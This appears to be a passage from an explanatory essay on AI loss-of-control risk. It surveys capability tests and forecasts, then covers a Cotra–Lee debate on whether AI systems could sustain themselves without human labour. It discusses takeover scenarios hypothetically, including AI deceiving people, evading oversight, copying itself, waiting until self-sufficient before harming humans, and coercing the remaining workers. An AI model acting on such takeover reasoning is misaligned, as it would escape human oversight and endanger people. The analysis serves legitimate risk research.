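A company's power is limited partly by its need for human cooperation. A company that wanted to poison a town's water to sell more bottled water would need chemists, drivers and managers to go along, and any of them could refuse or call the police. A company staffed entirely by AI agents wouldn't face this obstacle, but it would still depend on customers and on the people who supply its electricity and make repairs, and they could also refuse.

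But suppliers know much less than staff about what a company is doing. An employee can see what an instruction is for, and can refuse it while continuing with the rest of the job. An electrician who replaces a fan in a data centre can't tell whether the computers are designing drugs or planning a coup. A power company could shut down the whole data centre, but this might also cut off hospitals and banks that rely on the data centre, and copies of the same AI elsewhere would keep running. Customers could stop buying, but they have little reason to if the product is good and they know of no danger. A company that sold mainly to other automated companies would hardly need human customers.

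The comparison with companies is therefore reassuring only if people outside an automated company can find out what its AI systems are doing and get its suppliers to act together. Outsiders would have to arrange this deliberately, whereas an ordinary company needs staff, some of whom might blow the whistle.

### The conditions for losing control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which an international panel advises, defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In its account, this would happen only if the systems could undermine human control and tended to use this ability in harmful ways, and if people deployed them where they had the opportunity to do so.

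Abilities that could help AI systems gain power include planning and acting independently, deceiving and persuading people, recognizing tests, evading oversight, and making copies of themselves that keep running. An AI system would have to combine several of these over a long period. Its opportunities to use them depend on how important the surrounding systems are, what it can access, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that can rent computers has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

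In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of these abilities, but not at levels that would let them escape control. Agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The judgement was based partly on how long agents could work on their own, which has changed a lot since.

### What the tests measure

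METR estimates how long tasks would take a skilled person and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon keeps doubling at this rate, it will reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in just under two years.

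The trend in AI time horizons is better established than the exact numbers. METR's January 2026 update used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the same proportional increase in time horizon can mean very different amounts of progress. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

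Models are weaker where nobody can easily check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. The research organization Epoch AI has found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the results.

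*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as those Google observed. If this is right, a model that appears able to do a week's work might manage only an hour or so of the messier work its developer needs.

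The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work by giving agents real freelance projects and measuring how often their results are at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. The index measures whether an agent can satisfy a client who has already chosen the project and will pay for the result.

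Hacking is more directly relevant to escaping control. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but the practical improvement in finding them was less clear. A hacker must do both, and defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws first.

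None of these tests measures an AI system's ability to gain power. In a test, someone supplies the goal and the tools, nobody tries to stop the agent, and it can try again if it fails. An AI system that tried to take over would face opponents who adapt, and a failed attempt could alert people to the threat. It would also need to be more reliable than a 50% success rate, because a plan with ten steps that each work half the time succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. However, an AI system might not have to steal everything it needs, because people already give agents money, passwords and permission to act.

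### How soon?

Several forecasters now expect much more capable systems within about a year, mainly because AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached this estimate.

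In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts in response. They work at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

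Automating AI research wouldn't necessarily lead to accelerating progress that takes AI far beyond human ability. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats automation and acceleration as separate questions. Better AI supplies more research labour, but this speeds up progress only if there is enough computing power to test the new ideas. Otherwise slow experiments would hold back research, much as human checks limit how fast an AI system can finish a job. Davidson thinks the current doubling of speed rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

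### The abilities that would matter most

AI research is the most important ability in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario. If AI systems could do all AI research, and progress kept accelerating without much more computing power, one developer's system might get far ahead before others could catch up. But if experiments still took months, several developers would probably have similar systems, and none could count on having a weapon that the others didn't understand.

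Karnofsky's argument depends more on secret cooperation. In his scenario, a huge number of AI systems must pursue a common plan without alerting people, though none of them has to be a genius. If copies reliably reported one another, running more of them would make a plot harder to hide.

Grace's doubts would be much less reassuring if AI systems could keep money and computers without anyone's permission. Until they can, their power depends largely on what people allow them to do, and a very clever system might have less power than an ordinary company director.

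Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could hand over their influence to AI systems without any hacking or conspiracy. The systems would mainly need good enough judgement that companies and governments stop paying people to check the systems' decisions. METR's tests found that judgement was also the models' weakest area.

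## Could AI systems continue without human labour?

An AI system that gained power over people might still need them to run power stations and repair its computers. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes this need ending when an AI population becomes self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep copying itself indefinitely without people. The population includes the chips, factories, power plants and robots that the AI systems rely on.

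Being capable would not be enough for AI systems to continue without human labour. For example, AI systems might be able to maintain an electricity grid while people still do the maintenance. If everyone then died, the grid might fail before the systems could build robots to maintain it. Cotra expects any gap between AI systems being able to do such work and actually doing it to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would rush to automate whatever they could.

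### What the machines would have to do

AI systems would first need robots to maintain the power grid and data centres and replace worn-out parts. The systems would then have to multiply. At first they could rewrite their code so that more copies fit on the same chips, but eventually they would need more hardware. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes robots mining high-purity quartz, making it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and building new data centres and power plants.

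Growing indefinitely would be harder still. When a mine ran out, the systems would have to find another source or another material. They would also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and perhaps protect themselves from geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what people know today, and that the hardware might eventually be microscopic machines that, like bacteria, make copies of themselves from common elements such as carbon.

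*thoughts on ai 2027* includes a simple test of whether robots could keep their numbers up. Suppose 500 humanoid robots, working in machine shops and factories, can together make one new robot a day. They must make more than 500, plus replacements for the factory and its machines, before they wear out. So at a minimum:

robots made per robot per day × working life in days > 1

If building one robot takes 500 days of robot labour, a robot that lasts 1,000 days makes two successors on average, and the population can grow. A robot that lasts 100 days makes only a fifth of a successor, and the population dies out. The 500 days must include the labour of digging the ore and running the power station, because otherwise people are still doing part of the work.

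### Extinction and takeover

Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. If AI systems killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they too would soon stop working. An AI system that wants to survive and understands what it depends on therefore has a reason to wait. This doesn't protect people from a system that doesn't care about surviving or that makes a mistake.

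AI systems could take over without being self-sufficient if they kept people alive and working. They could also manipulate or force people into building, perhaps in secret, the machinery that would later replace them. Cotra suggests looking for early signs of this, since a system that tried to take over soon would probably also try to become less dependent on people.

### From advice to independence

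AI systems could pass through several stages between their present dependence on human labour and self-sufficiency. Suppose a cooling pump fails in a data centre. Today, an engineer may ask an AI system what is wrong, but she decides what to do and does it. At the next stage, the AI system decides, and a worker with a camera and an earpiece follows its instructions. Later, robots replace most pumps and call a person only for problems they can't handle, such as a bolt that has rusted solid. At full self-sufficiency, robots handle those problems too, and they also make the new pumps. Cotra expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without them.

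In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she measures dependence by how much output would fall if people stopped working. AI reaches *adequacy* in an industry when it can produce something, however little, without people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. The table illustrates this with invented figures for an industry that produces 100 units with both people and AI.

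| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 3 | 40 |
| Parity | 50 | 45 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 5 |

Farming hasn't reached adequacy. It would probably lose well over 90% of its output without machines, but the machines can't run a farm by themselves, so it would produce nothing without people. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner can only slow a chess program down.

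Cotra considers AI research and AI production especially important. AI production includes chips, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. She thinks AI is very close to adequacy in research, although she guesses that today's agents would get stuck within weeks if they had to do all the research themselves. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could then learn mining or electrical engineering from far less data than today's systems need, so automating production would mainly require building enough robots and putting them to work.

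Adequacy in production comes close to self-sufficiency but doesn't guarantee it. An industry that makes only 3% as many chips as before may not replace chips as fast as they fail. Supremacy in production goes far beyond self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks that by then every country would depend on a fully automated military, and that AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

### Ten years or fifty

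In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when an AI population will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen.

Lee bases this partly on his reporting about robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that brought people lunch. They worked so well that he expected them to be everywhere soon. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that thin profits and the need for repairs and human help slowed their spread. Cotra's forecast relies on much more capable AI and on companies automating physical work at the same time as software.

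### Brains or bodies

Cotra points out that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. She thinks they aren't very useful yet mainly because the AI that controls them isn't good enough. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A robot can dance, but it struggles to pick up something fragile without crushing it, and it has nothing like the sense of touch in a human hand. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that robots might make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars make up for poor vision with radar and lidar.

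Experiments that change the AI but keep the same body can help to separate the two. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes using only its own notes and code. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

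Astra and Fable used the same simulated body, so the gap between them must come from how they controlled it. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report on another simulated test, describes a clearer case, in which a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When instructed to hold the handles, the model lifted the pot steadily with both hands, so the body had been capable of the task. General-purpose models beat specialized robot controllers at following instructions and understanding space, but lagged behind one of them at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

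Better control has also brought rapid progress. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares systems by their odds of outscoring a system from October 2024. For two years, the leading system's odds doubled about every five months, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. Most of the recent jump came from Astra and Fable. But the best language model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks with real robots. Each success takes about half an hour and costs about $115 for the model alone, enough to pay a person $23 an hour for five hours.

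Results with more humanlike hands are mixed. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot with five-fingered hands succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36% at screwing one in and 32% at a task with a dustpan. Screwing in a bulb requires lining up the thread, so the failures could come from poor touch or poor control. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Cotra's view that AI is the main obstacle now. Lee could still be right that hands will become the obstacle once the AI improves.

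### Repairs and numbers

Lee's second worry is the upkeep of robots. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. If the motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, the robot may cost more than it earns, however clever its AI is.

Recent factory trials provide little evidence about whether AI systems could continue without human labour. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. In a trial of the model on car production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and put them into the right containers, succeeding 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). But Google didn't disclose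 how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) describes a trial in which a wheeled humanoid moved containers for more than eight hours, at 60 moves an hour, with a success rate above 90%. At that pace, even a 96% success rate would mean about 19 failed moves in eight hours. Somebody would have to stay nearby unless the robot could correct these itself. The trial was also far too short to show how often a robot needs new motors.

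Neither the Mercedes trial nor the Artificial Analysis test measures upkeep or supply. In a simulation, joints don't wear out and nobody has to make spare parts. A robot that sorts brackets perfectly still depends on a supply of brackets, electricity and replacement fingers.

Cotra asked whether we should expect robot production to keep doubling each year once robots are good enough, extrapolating the trend as we might for solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes fairly predictable once it has started, but said that improvements in reliability don't. About ten years ago, he said, Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

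Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. In ten years, they will have made about 10.2 million. That may meet Cotra's estimate that an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but it is only a tenth of Lee's lower figure. The number of working robots also depends on how long each one lasts. If each works for a year, about 5.1 million will be working in the tenth year, but if each works for only a week, there will be fewer than 100,000 at any one time.

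### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Chip-making also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a certain problem.

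Cotra gives two replies. Companies will have a financial reason to train AI on this work, so the AI may learn it before any experts disappear. AI may also become such a good learner that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first reply is more convincing, because Cotra's forecast gives AI years to work alongside the experts, while Lee's example removes them all overnight.

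Lee isn't sure the financial reason is so strong. He assumes that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks, and doubts that replacing the remaining people would make the plants run much faster. Cotra is thinking of new plants rather than faster ones. AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of them, can supply. Collier adds that a shortage of people with the right training has repeatedly hindered plans to build plants in the United States. Lee agrees that making more plants possible would be profitable.

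The learning itself may be slow. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, another debate with Cotra, Narayanan argues that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organizations. If a fault occurs once a year in each of 20 similar chip plants, AI gets at most 20 chances a year to learn to fix it.

Collier also asked about the many suppliers further back in the chain, where automating any one job might bring little profit. Cotra doesn't expect companies to automate these jobs one by one. Language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and write code around the same time, from very broad training, and she expects robots to learn physical jobs in a similar way.

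### How many people?

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. She finds it plausible that millions of robots could reduce that to thousands of people doing the odd jobs robots can't. Lee disagrees and expects companies to keep pairing cheap, specialized robots with people, so that a machine does 99% of a job and a person does the rest. Those people would also have to be in the right places, such as a particular mine in Chile or a crawl space where a cable needs connecting.

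A rough calculation supports Lee on this point. Suppose the supply chain has 100,000 sites, and each needs one person on call at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 40 of them, each site needs about four people, or about 400,000 in all. Robots would have to handle almost every emergency at almost every site to reduce that number to thousands.

AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would probably find some way, but he thinks matching the human body may require a different kind of technology that could take decades to develop. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as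 a bird and lands on a branch. This is perhaps their hardest disagreement to test, because it concerns how quickly systems far more intelligent than people could invent things that nobody has yet designed.

### Power over the people who do the work

If AI systems held power over people but still needed their labour, how long they could keep that power would depend partly on how easily they could replace anyone who refused to work. A specialist who is one of only 50 people able to repair a lithography machine has a lot of bargaining power, but she would lose most of it if an AI system knew how to repair the machine and could talk anyone through the job over an earpiece.

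If everyone refused to work for the AI systems, the outcome would depend on who could hold out longer. If the data centres had enough spare parts for six months, but people relied on AI systems to distribute food and had enough for only three weeks, the people would probably give in first, even though the systems couldn't keep running indefinitely without them. People would be in a much stronger position if they could feed themselves and cut off the electricity.

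The number of workers AI needs also matters, though a small number could help either AI or humans. Cotra, in a discussion with Lee, thinks that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it might get by with a small group that it coerces or that willingly takes its side. A thousand workers would be easier to pay or threaten than ten million. But they could also organize a strike more easily, and losing even a few of them might do serious damage.

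An AI system in this position would also have a reason to build robots. As robots replaced human workers, people's bargaining power would shrink every year, so waiting for a better moment to resist could be a mistake. AI control over people could therefore be lasting in practice well before AI became self-sufficient, but only if AI systems had first gained that control and could keep enough people working.

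### What the debaters would watch

Lee would watch humanoid robots most closely, because he expects specialized machines to keep needing people. He would change his mind if the robots' numbers, abilities, cost and ease of repair improved faster than he expects. He could change his mind even if the robots had poor hands, as long as they were cheap, reliable and common, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would see that as a sign that people remained essential.

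Cotra would track the quality of robotic hands and how many humanoid robots factories make each year. She would want to know whether $100 million could buy a great hand today, or whether nobody knows how to make one. If general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next few years, she would forecast a later date for the robot route. She would also like someone to map the whole supply chain for AI, from power stations to TSMC's plants, and work out which tasks people still do. She wants to know how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and how that number changes each year.
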